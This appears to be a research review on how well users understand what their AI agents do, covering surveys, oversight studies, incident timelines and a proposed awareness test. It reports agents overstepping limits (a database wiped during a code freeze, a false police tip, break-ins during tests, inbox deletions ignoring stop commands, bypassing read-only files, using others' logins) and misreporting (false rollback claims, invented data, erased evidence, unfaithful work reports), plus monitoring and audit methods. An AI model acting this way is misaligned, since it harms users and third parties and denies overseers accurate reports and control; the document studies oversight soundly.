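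The interviewees mostly lacked knowledge about things they could not see. One said, "I only understand the output of what it's giving me". Some were unsure how the agent decided when to ask for permission, or how it used their data. Another could not tell what the agent's sub-agents (helpers it starts and instructs by itself) were doing. One interviewee approved an action, and the agent did something other than what they expected.

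The survey percentages correspond to 84 of 115 respondents (73.0%) who claimed full understanding and 72 who doubted that agents were doing what they claimed, so at least 41 people must have said both. Both answers can be true, since someone may understand agents well enough to know that they misreport. But a person who doubts her agent's account of a run, and has not checked it, does not fully know what happened in that run. In a later question, only 29 of 107 people called agents transparent without qualification, so at least 47 people claimed full understanding of agents that they did not consider fully transparent.

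None of this shows that anyone was wrong. Two programmers could both claim full understanding in the survey, even if one could list every file her agent changed last night and the other didn't know that his agent had installed a new package. To count the second programmer as mistaken, a researcher would need a record of what his agent did in that session and a question such as "Did the agent install anything?" The 84 people may also have meant different things by "understanding", such as knowing what the finished code does or knowing how agents work in general.

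Salerno and colleagues caution that people usually overestimate their understanding. The programmers who felt confident but missed planted defects are another reason to suspect that some of the 84 were mistaken, though we can't use their results to estimate how many.

### How developers keep up

About 74% of the survey respondents said they manually review their agent's changes, and 67% said they check its reasoning or logs. However, 42% said they sometimes skip the reasoning or read less of it because they are tired, short of time or faced with too much of it.

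For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 and identified four forms of oversight. Each form could teach a user something different about the agent.

| Form of oversight | Example | What the user could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Control beforehand | Listing files the agent must never delete | What the agent is able to do |
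| Planning with the agent | Agreeing on a design before it writes code | What it is supposed to do |
| Monitoring in real time | Reading the action log during a run | What it is doing |
| Review afterwards | Reading the changed code | What it has done |

The developers rarely monitored their agents in real time and mostly reviewed the work afterwards. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest this was because the developers split their work into small tasks, which the agents finished quickly. Some developers also did little to control the agent beforehand. One had barely changed the default settings, and another used an agent that a different team had set up and didn't know who had chosen the underlying model. These developers could know the finished code well without knowing much about what the agent was permitted to do.

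Reviewing the code was also hard, because there was a lot of it and the developers had not written it. They used four shortcuts:

- treating the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it did
- treating passing tests as proof that the code was correct
- skimming summaries and parts of the code for anything odd
- trusting the agent when they were working with something unfamiliar.

Earlier experiments show how the first two shortcuts can fail. People accepted wrong answers because the agent's plan looked sensible, and programmers handed over faulty code that had passed its checks. The last shortcut is perhaps the most worrying, because it leads people to check least where they are least able to notice a problem. One developer who had not known the programming language Go a month earlier had released a feature written in it. The developer had read every line, yet said, "I'm not a judge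 of Go, but it works."

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, and for some work that view is reasonable. One developer let the agent "run wild" on prototypes whose design didn't matter. Another developer read and approved every line of code in serious projects, because colleagues in meetings would rely on that developer to know exactly how it worked. How much people learn about an agent's work may therefore depend on whether they expect to have to explain it.

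Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and all of them described their own habits. Salerno and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study that found a gap between how reviewers said they would review code and how they actually reviewed it.

### A right answer from one fly

Passi and Singh (2026) did fieldwork for the research institute Data & Society with a computational biology team that was testing agents on ordinary scientific tasks. Their paper, *The Oversight Fallacy*, describes how researchers in the laboratory compared their beliefs about an agent's work with a record of it.

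In one task, the agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. The accepted method was to calculate an average for each fly, then average those values across the group. The agent produced a tidy file whose figures fell within the allowed margin of error, and the scientists at first believed it had succeeded. When they reviewed how it got them, they found that it had used one fly to represent the whole group, and that fly happened to move at close to the average speed.

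The output check missed this because measuring one fly can give the same result as measuring the whole group. For example, if three flies average 8, 10 and 12 millimetres per second, the group average is 10, and an agent that measures only the second fly also reports 10. In a quiz taken before they reviewed the run, the scientists could have answered "What was the average speed?" correctly and "How many flies did the agent use?" incorrectly. An answer key based only on the agent's output would not have revealed their mistake.

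The case shows that experts can misunderstand an agent's work even when its answer is right, but not how often this happens, since Passi and Singh chose the case to illustrate their argument. The team was there to evaluate agents, so it probably examined the agent's work more closely than most users would.

The lead researcher described another error that would be even easier to miss. An agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground or in the air. Some software numbers video frames from zero and some from one, so an agent that moves data between the two can attach every label to the wrong frame. The researcher's quick check was to graph the left and right legs, which should alternate as a fly walks. This would reveal a serious mix-up, but the graph would look almost the same if the labels were off by one frame. An expert's glance at a well-chosen graph is much better than skimming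 at random, but it only catches errors that visibly change the graph.

The team also debated how much of the method to spell out in its instructions to the agent. They worried that detailed instructions would leave the agent too little to work out and make the test too easy. An ordinary user faces a different trade-off. Giving the agent only a goal saves her time at the start, but she has more to find out afterwards than if she had specified each step and only had to check that the agent followed them.

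### Misunderstanding what the agent can do

The biologists and software developers had technical training that many users lack. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026) studied 31 people who had never used agents, though most of them used chatbots often. Each person spent an hour on two tasks with Operator, an agent from OpenAI, or Manus, a competing product. The tasks were to plan a three-day holiday, make slides for a ten-minute talk or decide how to spend $2,000 on personal development.

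Participants thought aloud as they worked, and an interviewer periodically asked what they thought was happening and what they expected next. Like SPAM probes, these questions came while the task continued and the display stayed visible. The researchers also recorded the screen to compare what participants believed with what was on it. They did not score the answers, so the study identifies misunderstandings but does not measure how common each one was.

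Some people expected too little of the agent. One thought they had to supply source material for the slides and was surprised when the agent did the research. Others split a task into steps and typed only the first, which the agent treated as the whole job.

The "Take Over" button caused a different kind of confusion. It gives the user control of the agent's browser, for example to enter a password, until they hand it back. When Operator prompted one participant to take over and sign in to Google Slides, the participant thought it was telling them to make the slides: "you're throwing the job back at me". They misread the prompt because of a gap in capability knowledge. They had expected Operator to produce slides by itself and did not know that it needed an outside website.

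Many participants also failed to recognise when the agent was stuck. Fourteen of the 31 encountered at least one operational error, such as a website blocking the agent as a suspected bot. Operator generally froze without an error message, and people blamed the website, their own computer or themselves. One said, "I didn't realize it was failing". The study report does not give the number of participants who missed an error. As with some of the planted attacks, users' attainable awareness was low because the screen did not explain the problem.

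Several participants wanted a pause or stop button. Passi and Singh point out that the button is little use to users who cannot tell when to press it. For example, a user who thinks a frozen agent is still working has no reason to stop it.

Participants were nevertheless fairly satisfied, with average usability ratings ranging from about 70 to 91 out of 100 across the combinations of agent and task. The lowest average was for making slides with Operator, where the agent was often blocked. The ratings therefore reflected some of the trouble, but they did not measure whether participants knew what had caused it.

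These were first encounters, and some of the confusion would probably fade with practice. OpenAI has since merged Operator into ChatGPT's agent, so the interface details are out of date.

### Losing track of several agents

Experienced users can also lose track of their agents when they run several at once. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 people at a Microsoft research organisation who regularly did this, most commonly with three coding sessions. One said they "couldn't even remember what I had told Copilot" in another window. Participants most consistently missed errors and requests for clarification, and sometimes returned to a session to find it had been waiting for them. To keep track, they wrote notes and arranged their windows so they could see every session at a glance.

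The researchers then built ParallelPilot, which helps users divide up work, logs each session and shows every agent's status on a dashboard. An agent's card blinks when the agent needs attention. Sixteen developers each worked on one project with ParallelPilot and another without it, with six tasks and 20 minutes per project. To balance out practice effects, half of the combinations of order and project put ParallelPilot first.

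| Measure | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks finished per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 | 0.003 |
| Had a clear picture of overall progress* | 3.44 | 6.06 | <0.001 |
| Noticed when agents finished or needed input* | 3.63 | 6.19 | <0.001 |
| Knew what each agent was working on* | 4.00 | 5.06 | 0.044 |
| Felt in control* | 3.94 | 4.31 | 0.414 |
| Interventions successfully redirected the agent* | 3.94 | 4.13 | 0.603 |

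*Participants' own ratings, from 1 to 7.

Participants finished tasks 63% faster and rated themselves much better informed. It is believable that they got better at noticing when an agent needed input, because a blinking card is easy to see. Shorter waits would also help explain the faster work. But Long and colleagues did not test awareness with factual questions, although they had session logs. Participants also knew which tool was new and had watched a training video about it, which may have raised their ratings.

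The gain in awareness looks less certain when the question is more specific. Ratings of overall progress rose by more than 2.6 points, but ratings of knowing what each agent was working on rose by only about one, and that result was no longer reliable after correction for the number of tests. A tidy dashboard could make users feel strongly that they have a clear picture without teaching them much about any one agent. A language model also wrote the dashboard's summaries, so users could believe a summary that was wrong.

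The study found no reliable change in perceived control, though with only 16 participants it could have missed a modest improvement. This result fits the idea that users can know which agent needs help without knowing enough about its work to direct it. One participant preferred to work without ParallelPilot, partly because they had ended up "not thinking as hard" with it.

The speed gain may also be larger than it would be at work, because participants did not have to review or merge the agents' code. They ran about one more agent at once with ParallelPilot, so they would have had more to understand if asked to explain the result.

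### Approvals, automatic approval and interruptions

Companies that run agents can see what users do across many sessions. Anthropic has published several analyses of Claude Code. The approval figures below are from its August 2026 article about replacing most permission prompts with an automated check. The figures on experience are from its February 2026 study, as reported by Blockchain News and The Decoder.

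| What users did | How often |
|---|---|
| Approved a request for permission | 97% of requests |
| Rejected a plan that the agent proposed | 39% of plans |
| Started with permission checks switched off | 25% of interactive sessions |
| Approved everything automatically, as new users | About 20% of sessions |
| Approved everything automatically, by their 750th session | Over 40% of sessions |
| Interrupted the agent, as new users | About 5% of turns |
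| Interrupted the agent, as experienced users | About 9% of turns |

Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many people click without reviewing the command. This is plausible, especially given how many of its paid testers approved a dangerous one. But if 97% of the commands were harmless, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97%, so the approval rate alone cannot distinguish careful reviewers from people who approve commands without reading them. Users of the same product reject plans at a high rate, which shows that they do object to some things. They may read plans more carefully, or they may disagree with them more often because there are many reasonable ways to do a job.

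The rise in interruptions also has several possible explanations. Experienced users may have stopped approving each step and started watching for trouble instead. However, users who approve every command can refuse one at the prompt, so they have less need to interrupt. People who reach 750 sessions may also differ from those who give up after ten, so some of the change may not be due to experience.

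Settings files record what users have allowed their agents to do. As of June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a standing rule that let the agent run some commands without asking. Most of these users had allowed any command that runs through a general-purpose programming tool such as Python. Anthropic considers this almost the same as allowing everything, because a Python program can delete files or send data elsewhere. A user who wrote the rule so that her agent could run tests might not realise this, but nobody has reported asking these users what they think they allowed.

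Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a language model to classify about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. On average, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it. Users should therefore already know most of the goals, but they have to learn many of the details from the agent.

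Each prompt led to an average of about ten actions and 2,400 words of output. Reading that much would take ten minutes at 238 words per minute, a speed that Long and colleagues cite for ordinary non-fiction, and code is probably slower to read. Experts are better able to understand what an agent did, but they also have more to keep up with. Their prompts typically led to about 12 actions and 3,200 words, compared with five actions and 600 words for novices.

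### Opening, clicking and stopping

Suppose the user whose agent moved her trip opens the trace, scrolls to the end and closes it after 40 seconds. The product can log all of this, but the log doesn't show whether she read about the hotel's cancellation fee or scrolled past it while looking for her new flight number. If she never opens the trace, she may still know about the fee because the hotel emailed her a receipt.

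A record of a user stopping the agent is equally ambiguous. If a user presses "stop" while the agent is deleting messages, she may have noticed the deletions and wanted to save the rest, or she may have needed her laptop for a meeting. An interruption just after a mistake is some evidence that the user noticed it, but the timing could be a coincidence.

Users' messages are often more informative. If a user writes, "Why did you cancel the hotel? I wanted to keep that room", she clearly knows about the cancellation. The model that classified the 400,000 sessions used corrections like this as one sign of a user's expertise. But a transcript shows only what a user has a reason to mention. Someone who knows about the cancellation and is happy with it will probably write nothing, and so will someone who has not noticed it. Counting such remarks would therefore give only a minimum for what users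 knew.

Anthropic used a model to grade sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting records from a live database, compared with 2.4% of those in which an automated check reviewed the actions. These figures compare what users requested with what happened, but they do not measure whether users in the manual-approval sessions understood the harmful actions that went ahead.

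In August 2026, Anthropic made the automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans. Most actions on those plans now go ahead without an approval prompt, so future approval rates will reflect fewer and less typical users' decisions.

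## Incidents and how people learned of them

Usage records rarely show when a user learned what her agent had done. Incident reports sometimes do, because somebody investigates and publishes dates. Those dates give the detection delay, which is the time between when an agent acts and when the user learns of it. If the action affects other people, there is also a reporting delay before the user tells them.

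Each action has its own detection delay. Suppose the agent that is moving the trip emails the client at 10:02. If the user sees the email in the trace at 10:30, the delay is 28 minutes, and if she learns of it from the client's reply at 4 p.m., it is almost six hours. She may never learn that the agent opened her bank statement, in which case that delay has no end.

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

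In July 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One page was on a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. Claude filled in the form, claiming to recall someone "matching the description" near the scene. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) gives most of the dates.

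| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the tip |
|---|---|---|
| July 18, 11:27 p.m. | Claude submitted the tip | 0 |
| September 28 | Anthropic discovered it | 72 |
| October 7 | Anthropic told the police | 81 |
| October 9 | Anthropic published a report | 83 |

The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" unacceptable. Detection took 72 days and reporting took another nine, so reporting immediately after detection would have shortened the delay by only about a ninth. Shortening it further would have required someone to look at the run sooner.

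Dmytro Syzov (2026) writes in *Anthropic Cannot Reliably Control Its AI Agents*, a Ukrainian news report, that Anthropic found this and similar cases during a review of its models' activity that began in July. Anthropic therefore found the tip about two months into the review. The task was only an example, so probably nobody was waiting for its result.

The police also had a record of the tip. It went to spam and never reached homicide investigators, but officers found it in the site's records after Anthropic told them about it. An outsider can notice the effect of an agent's action long before anyone connects it to the agent. If an investigator had read the tip in July, the police would have known about it but probably not that an AI model had written it.

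Claude's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. Asking the staff "Can the agent send a form to a real organisation?" before the run began might have exposed this gap. A question about past activity could have helped only after July 18.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says the cases it covers had minimal real-world impact. The tip had little effect partly because it went to spam. The long delay is weak evidence about ordinary users, because Anthropic has an enormous number of runs to check, while someone who sends an agent on one errand can read its one trace.

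### An inbox that kept emptying

Yan introduces the study of permission rules with an incident in which the detection delay was very short. A safety researcher had told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to.

Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, was following her OpenClaw agent from her phone and saw its deletions as they happened. Her messages telling it to stop had no effect, so she ran to its computer and stopped it there. The public learned of the incident from her posts on X in February 2026.

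Yue knew what her agent was doing but could not stop it immediately. A measure of detection delay leaves out the time between noticing a problem and stopping it. Suppose an agent deletes one message per second. If its user notices after ten seconds and needs another two minutes to reach the computer, she loses 130 messages. Noticing in half the time would save five of them, while a stop button that worked from her phone could save almost 120.

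She knew less about what the agent would do next. By her account, it had worked well on a small practice inbox, so she trusted it with the real one. She thought the larger inbox had made the agent condense its record of the conversation and lose her instruction. This was her own diagnosis, but it fits a known weakness of agents on long tasks. If she was right, she knew what she had told the agent but not that the instruction no longer affected it. Before the run, she would have given a confident wrong answer to a projection question such as "What will it do when it finds a message to delete?"

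### A deleted database and a false account of the damage

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an application with the coding agent on Replit, a platform for creating and running software, and was posting about the project on X. About nine days in, he had declared a code freeze, meaning that the agent was to change nothing without his permission. The agent still ran a command that wiped the live production database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives.

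Lemkin apparently learned of the deletion within a day. When he questioned the agent, it wrote that it had deleted the data without permission and had "panicked" after seeing empty results from the database. It also wrote that Replit's rollback feature, which returns a project to an earlier state, could not recover the data, but the rollback worked when Lemkin tried it.

His posts around July 18 alerted others. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied publicly within days that the company had seen them, so Replit, which ran the agent, seems to have learned of the problem from its customer. Masad called the deletion unacceptable and announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones.

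Lemkin knew that the data was missing before he knew that he could recover it. In Endsley's terms, he had perceived the deletion but misunderstood its consequences. A single detection delay for the incident would hide how long he took to learn that the data was recoverable, and that delay mattered more to what he did next. If he had believed the agent, he might have rebuilt the database by hand, and later accounts would probably have wrongly reported that the data was permanently lost.

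The agent's confession was also weaker evidence than it appeared. Lemkin could confirm the deletion by looking at the database, but he could find out that the agent was wrong about the rollback only by trying it. He had no similar way to check its claim that it had "panicked", and an agent's explanation may not reflect what caused its actions. Lemkin also reported that the agent had earlier covered up bugs with invented data and misreported test results, so he had reason to doubt what it told him.

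### Actions that never become incidents

These three cases show that detection can take moments or months. The usual delay can't be inferred from them, because incident reports leave out actions that nobody noticed. If Anthropic had not reviewed its runs, the Philadelphia tip would probably still be in a spam folder, and no list of incidents would include it.

The missing cases also make the delays look shorter than they are. Suppose ten agents each do something unwanted on January 1. Three users find out after one day, three after 30 days and two after 200 days, and two never do. Someone who collects reports on March 1 will find six cases with an average delay of 15.5 days. Someone who collects them at the end of the year will find eight cases with an average delay of about 62 days, and will still miss the two users who never found out.

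A better measure would be the share of users who knew after a given time, which here is 30% after one day, 60% after 30 days and 80% after a year. But calculating it requires knowing that there were ten actions in total.

Incidents that come to light receive uneven attention. The AI Incident Database, which collects press reports, lists 16 reports for a case in which Claude reportedly compromised a real company's live systems, and one for a case said to involve at least 10,000 chatbots that promoted eating disorders, self-harm or sexualised minors. Reporters understandably prefer to cover a break-in or a false murder tip than an agent that paid a $12 fee without telling the user, although users may face such fees far more often. Yue's and Lemkin's cases also became known because both posted about them to an audience.

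For some investigations, the total number of runs reviewed is known. In July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 cybersecurity test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and found three in which it had done so and broken into real organisations' systems, according to Fortune (2026) and ABC News. That is about one run in 47,000. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs, or 21%.

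The second rate is almost 10,000 times the first, but the two are not directly comparable. The institute deliberately gave the model internet access, while many of Anthropic's runs may never have connected to it. The two counts also used different definitions, since an action can be unsanctioned without being a break-in. Both sets of tests ran without the usual cyber safeguards, so neither rate applies to ordinary use, such as asking an agent to tidy an email inbox.

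### Searching for trouble and sampling at random

Anthropic's search also missed a fourth break-in, from January, which went undetected for about seven months. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company had used AI agents to find the relevant transcripts quickly, and the agents overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff came across these runs, which contained the break-in, in August while preparing transcripts for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

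The company then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%. Claude reviewed those and found the same four break-ins but nothing else as severe. Anthropic published this result on September 9, when the Philadelphia tip was almost eight weeks old and still undiscovered. The tip may not have been among those transcripts, or the review may have passed over it as less serious.

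*Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a real-time classifier that Anthropic has since built. It looks for a model that aggressively probes or tries to escape a test environment, or that unexpectedly gets internet access. When it finds one, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Cases it recognises could be detected within moments instead of months. However, it might not have caught the false tip, because Claude was supposed to be visiting web pages.

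A regular audit of randomly chosen runs would cover actions that nobody had thought to search for. Auditors would read the full system logs of each sampled run, rather than the agent's summary, and compare them with what the principal had requested. Because they would choose runs before knowing whether anything had gone wrong, unremarkable failures would be as likely to appear in the sample as striking ones.

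Suppose auditors review 1,000 runs in a month and find overreach in 20. They can estimate that overreach occurs in about 2% of runs, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.3% to 3.1%. Before telling the 20 principals what the audit found, the auditors could ask them what they already knew. If 12 already knew about the action, the estimated share is 60%, with an interval of about 39% to 78%. Several months of audits would narrow that interval. They would also include runs of different ages, so the auditors could estimate how many principals know after a day, a week or a month. The sample would include principals who would never have found out without the audit.

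Random sampling is poor at finding rare disasters. If one run in 47,000 involves a break-in, a sample of 1,000 has about a 2% chance of including one. Auditors would need to read about 141,000 runs for a 95% chance. They are better off using a targeted search for these cases and keeping random samples for estimating how often more common problems occur, such as agents paying unexpected fees or deleting messages their users wanted.

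An audit of personal agents would involve reading people's mail and bank records, so it would need their permission. The results would describe only the people who agreed, who may be more careful with their agents or have less to hide than those who refused. A company auditing its own internal agents has less of this problem, since it already holds the transcripts. It can also record when its staff first learned of each action, as Anthropic did for the Philadelphia tip.

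## Building a test for an agent's user

To find out what a user knew, auditors need good questions and verified answers. The trip example is small enough to build such a test in full. Suppose researchers recruit people to give an agent the same errand in staged accounts. The researchers control the mailbox, bank statements, airline, hotel and client, and they script the agent's actions so that every run is the same. Each participant asks the agent to move the trip to Wednesday and tidy the related email, does other work for six minutes, and then comes back.

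### What the agent did

The researchers first need an answer key for the agent's actions that doesn't come from the agent's summary. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classifies problems that users described in online posts. In 679 cases (10.3%), agents misreported their own actions. Summaries also leave things out. In *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026), researchers planted files that could run in place of the program modules an agent meant to use. The planted code ran in 62 trials, but the agents' final reports mentioned a security problem in only 13. One agent claimed that the planted file had never run, although independent logs recorded 19 runs.

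System logs are better evidence, but Sun and colleagues treat a tool call as proof only of an attempt unless the log also shows a successful result. Even a successful step may not have the effect that the agent promises. In one case from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), an agent raised a service's default limit from 100 results to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see everything, but the page still requested only 100 results. Researchers therefore have to check outcomes as well, for instance by opening the client's mailbox to see whether the email arrived.

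Outcomes alone are not enough either. *EnvOpt* (2026) describes two runs in which an agent tried to deliver audio clips before it had permission, and the system refused. The agent admitted this in one run but claimed in the other that it had delivered the clips. Both runs ended with a proper delivery, so an automatic check of the final state gave both full marks. Agents can also erase evidence. In the planted-file trials, some deleted or overwrote the file that showed the code had run. Researchers should keep the logs somewhere the agent cannot write to, and include the work of any sub-agents. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) notes that Anthropic has acknowledged its Opus 5 model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

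*HINTBench* (2026), a benchmark of agent failures that involve no attacker, judges an action and the agent's later report of it separately. The answer key for the trip could do the same. The details below are invented.

| Event | Log | Checked outcome | Agent's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email to the client | Mail service accepted it | It is in the client's mailbox | Does not mention it |
| Hotel cancellation | Hotel's site confirmed it | Hotel charged $90 | Does not mention it |
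| Deleted messages | 14 attempts, 12 confirmed | 12 messages are gone | "Your inbox is tidy" |
| Bank statement | Agent opened the file once | Nothing to check | Does not mention it |

"The agent deleted 14 messages" is therefore false, though someone who counted the attempts in the trace might reasonably believe it. Researchers also need evidence to mark a statement as false. They can mark "The agent phoned the hotel" as false only if the log would have recorded a call.

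Scoring a question asked during the run requires knowing the correct answer at that moment, and agents' progress messages are a poor source for it. Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, had agents handle simulated customer-service cases and end each message with a tag for the current stage of the task. gpt-4.1 and gpt-5.5 gave the right stage more than 90% of the time before they acted and about 88% of the time after they finished, but only 6–12% of the time in between. Most of the wrong mid-task tags named a stage the agent had already passed. The newer gpt-6-astra was always right mid-task but described more than half of finished tasks as unfinished.

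The instruction to add tags was artificial, so everyday progress messages may be more or less accurate than those tags. But a user who reads "still comparing flights" after the agent has cancelled her hotel will answer a probe wrongly because the message misled her. Wang, Wang and Wu also worked out each correct stage before they looked at the model's tag. Researchers who test users should write the answer key before they see any answers, so that they are not tempted to accept answers that are only nearly right.

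### What the agent could have done

The capability quiz needs its own answer key. Researchers should base the key on limits that software enforces, such as a spending cap at the payment service, because an agent may ignore a written instruction.

Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, had three models continue real coding sessions while another model played the user and simulated the computer. When a task required changing a read-only file, the models tried to get around the protection in 87% to 94% of sessions. When they added a written rule against this, two of the models stopped completely, but Kimi K3 still did it in 13% of sessions.

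Suppose the user has written "never spend more than $50" in her agent's instructions. A good quiz would include both the statement that she has told the agent not to spend more and the statement that it cannot spend more, because she may not have noticed the difference. The first is true, but the second is true only if the payment service enforces the limit.

A trial run will not always show what an agent can do, since the agent may decline an action it could take. Researchers can use the agent's own login to attempt each action directly, such as a $60 payment, and see whether the service refuses. They should also search the files the agent can read for other people's logins. When a service rejected the agent's own login in Lim and Neo's sessions, the models used a colleague's in 1 to 6 of every 100.

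### Choosing what to ask about

Most entries in the log will not matter to the user. Sun and colleagues' benchmark, AgentMonBench, can help pick out those that do. Part of it is a set of 100 real programming sessions in which the user later objected to one of the agent's decisions. AgentMonBench describes each decision in three sentences: what the agent did, what resulted, and what the user should have had a chance to confirm. For the trip, a description might read, "The agent emailed the client to propose Wednesday. The client learned of the change before the user had seen the wording. The user should confirm whether to send the message."

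They then labelled each decision as one the agent must disclose or one worth disclosing. An agent must disclose a decision if, for example, it breaks an explicit instruction, risks substantial rework or would probably change the user's choice if she knew about it. Decisions worth disclosing are less risky and easier to revise. Two reviewers reached the same judgement on 93 of the 100 sessions.

Because these sessions all begin with a user's objection, the benchmark leaves out decisions that no user noticed. An awareness test needs those decisions most, so the researchers should go through the whole log instead of waiting for complaints.

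A language model could draft the list, but a person should check it. Sun and colleagues tested whether models could tell if a session contained a decision that the agent should have disclosed. GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 90% of the sessions with such a decision and 88% of those without one. GLM-5.3 flagged 46% and 36%. When the researchers reorganised the sessions so that related evidence appeared together, GLM-5.3 improved to 54% and 16%, but it still missed almost half of the sessions with such a decision. Longer sessions were also harder, with three models pointing to the right evidence 42% of the time on average in the longest third of sessions, compared with 67% in the shortest third.

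Lim and Neo's rubric for overreach helps rank the actions on the list. It has one scale from 1 to 10 for how far an agent went beyond what the user authorised, and another for the consequences. The first score depends on whether the task required the action, whether it would surprise a reasonable user and whether it broke a stated rule. Not telling the user about the action also raises this score, but it doesn't affect the consequence score because disclosure doesn't change what the action did. An unauthorised email to an outsider scores 9 for consequences because nobody can unsend it.

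The rubric needs two changes for an awareness test. It rates consequences only for unauthorised actions, so if moving the trip implied writing to the client, the email would get the lowest score even though the user would need to know about it. The rubric also treats reading files as harmless exploration, so it would not count the agent reading the bank statement, which many users would object to. In Yan's simulated day, about two-thirds of the people who decided on every action refused to let the agent read recent bank transactions. Researchers could therefore rate the consequences of every action, include privacy among those consequences, and ask a separate group of users which facts they would want to know.

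From the ranked list, the researchers write 12 true statements and eight false ones. They give the true statements about the client email, the deleted messages and the hotel fee a weight of 5 each. The other nine true ones, which include the bank statement and the new flight time, get a weight of 1 each. The false statements should describe things an agent might well have done, such as asking the hotel to move the booking. Logs of other agents doing the same errand are a good source of these.

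### When to ask

| Time | Test | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Before the run | Capability quiz | What she thinks the agent can do |
| Three minutes into the run | "What is the agent doing now?" | What she knows while it works |
| On her return | Closed-book test | What she has taken in |
| Straight afterwards | Open-book test | What she can find in the trace |
| A week later | Closed-book retest | What she still remembers |

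When the user returns, she should have a few minutes to use the agent's report and trace as she normally would. The researchers record whether she opens the trace. The closed-book test then begins with "Did you notice anything unusual?", followed by "What did the agent do?" The 20 statements come last because they contain hints.

Two people should mark the open answers against the answer key and accept any wording that shows the user knows the fact. Requiring a strict format can make scores inaccurate. Wang, Wang and Wu's software at first marked all of gpt-6-astra's stage tags wrong because the model had wrapped its replies in extra formatting.

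The open-book test covers the facts the user got wrong and some new ones. It shows whether she could have learned from the trace what she missed.

For the retest, the researchers should reword the questions and add some about facts they held back from the earlier tests. Answering a question can help people remember the answer, so the held-back facts give a better idea of how much an ordinary user forgets.

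The researchers randomly assign participants to four groups to measure how much the earlier questions change what they look at. One group gets the capability quiz, one gets the question during the run, one gets both, and one gets neither. Everyone takes the tests on return. If the group with no earlier questions opens the trace less often or scores lower, the questions probably made the other groups more attentive, and the group without them is the best guide to ordinary use.

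Small groups could miss such an effect. If participants' scores have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, a comparison of two groups of 35 has about an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference. Detecting a five-point difference with the same reliability would take about 140 people in each group.

### Scoring 20 statements

Suppose the user agrees with 9 of the 12 true statements and 2 of the 8 false ones. She has judged 15 of the 20 correctly, or 75%. This score depends partly on how readily she agrees, because someone who agreed with everything would score 60% without knowing anything.

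Signal detection theory, which comes from research on perception, separates knowledge from readiness to agree. The user's hit rate is the share of true statements she accepts, 9/12 or 0.75. Her false-alarm rate is the share of false statements she accepts, 2/8 or 0.25. Her sensitivity, called d-prime, comes from the standard formula that Nartker and colleagues give:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

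The function z turns a rate into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. A rate of 0.5 gives zero, 0.75 gives about 0.674 and 0.25 gives about −0.674. Her d-prime is therefore 0.674 + 0.674, or about 1.35.

Someone who cannot tell true statements from false ones has a d-prime of zero, no matter how often she agrees. D-prime can also be calculated for the models that judged programming sessions. GPT-5.6 Luna's rates of 90% and 88% give a d-prime of only 0.11, so it could barely tell the two kinds of session apart.

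*Quantitative Analysis of Situational Awareness (QUASA)* (McGuinness, 2004) applied this theory to true-or-false probes and combined them with self-ratings. *Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness (QASA)* (Edgar, Catherwood and colleagues, 2018) describes a later version that scores actual awareness, perceived awareness and bias. Bias, a person's tendency to accept or reject information, could be useful to an agent's designer. A user who accepts too many statements thinks the agent did things it never did, while one who rejects too many underestimates how much it did.

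The formula for d-prime assumes that a person's impressions of true and false statements follow bell curves of equal width. Edgar and colleagues consider the bell curves plausible but the equal widths much less so, and they generally use a measure that needs neither assumption. The formula also fails when a rate is exactly 0 or 1, which happens easily with eight false statements. A common remedy is to add 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total before calculating the rates. This would lower the user's d-prime from 1.35 to 1.20, so small differences in d-prime mean little in a test this short.

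The user also rates her confidence in each answer, from 50% for a guess to 100% for certainty. If her ratings average 85% but she got 75% of the answers right, her ratings are 10 points too high. A breakdown, again with invented figures, shows where she is overconfident.

| Her confidence | Answers | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 8 |
| 80% | 6 | 4 |
| 55% | 4 | 3 |

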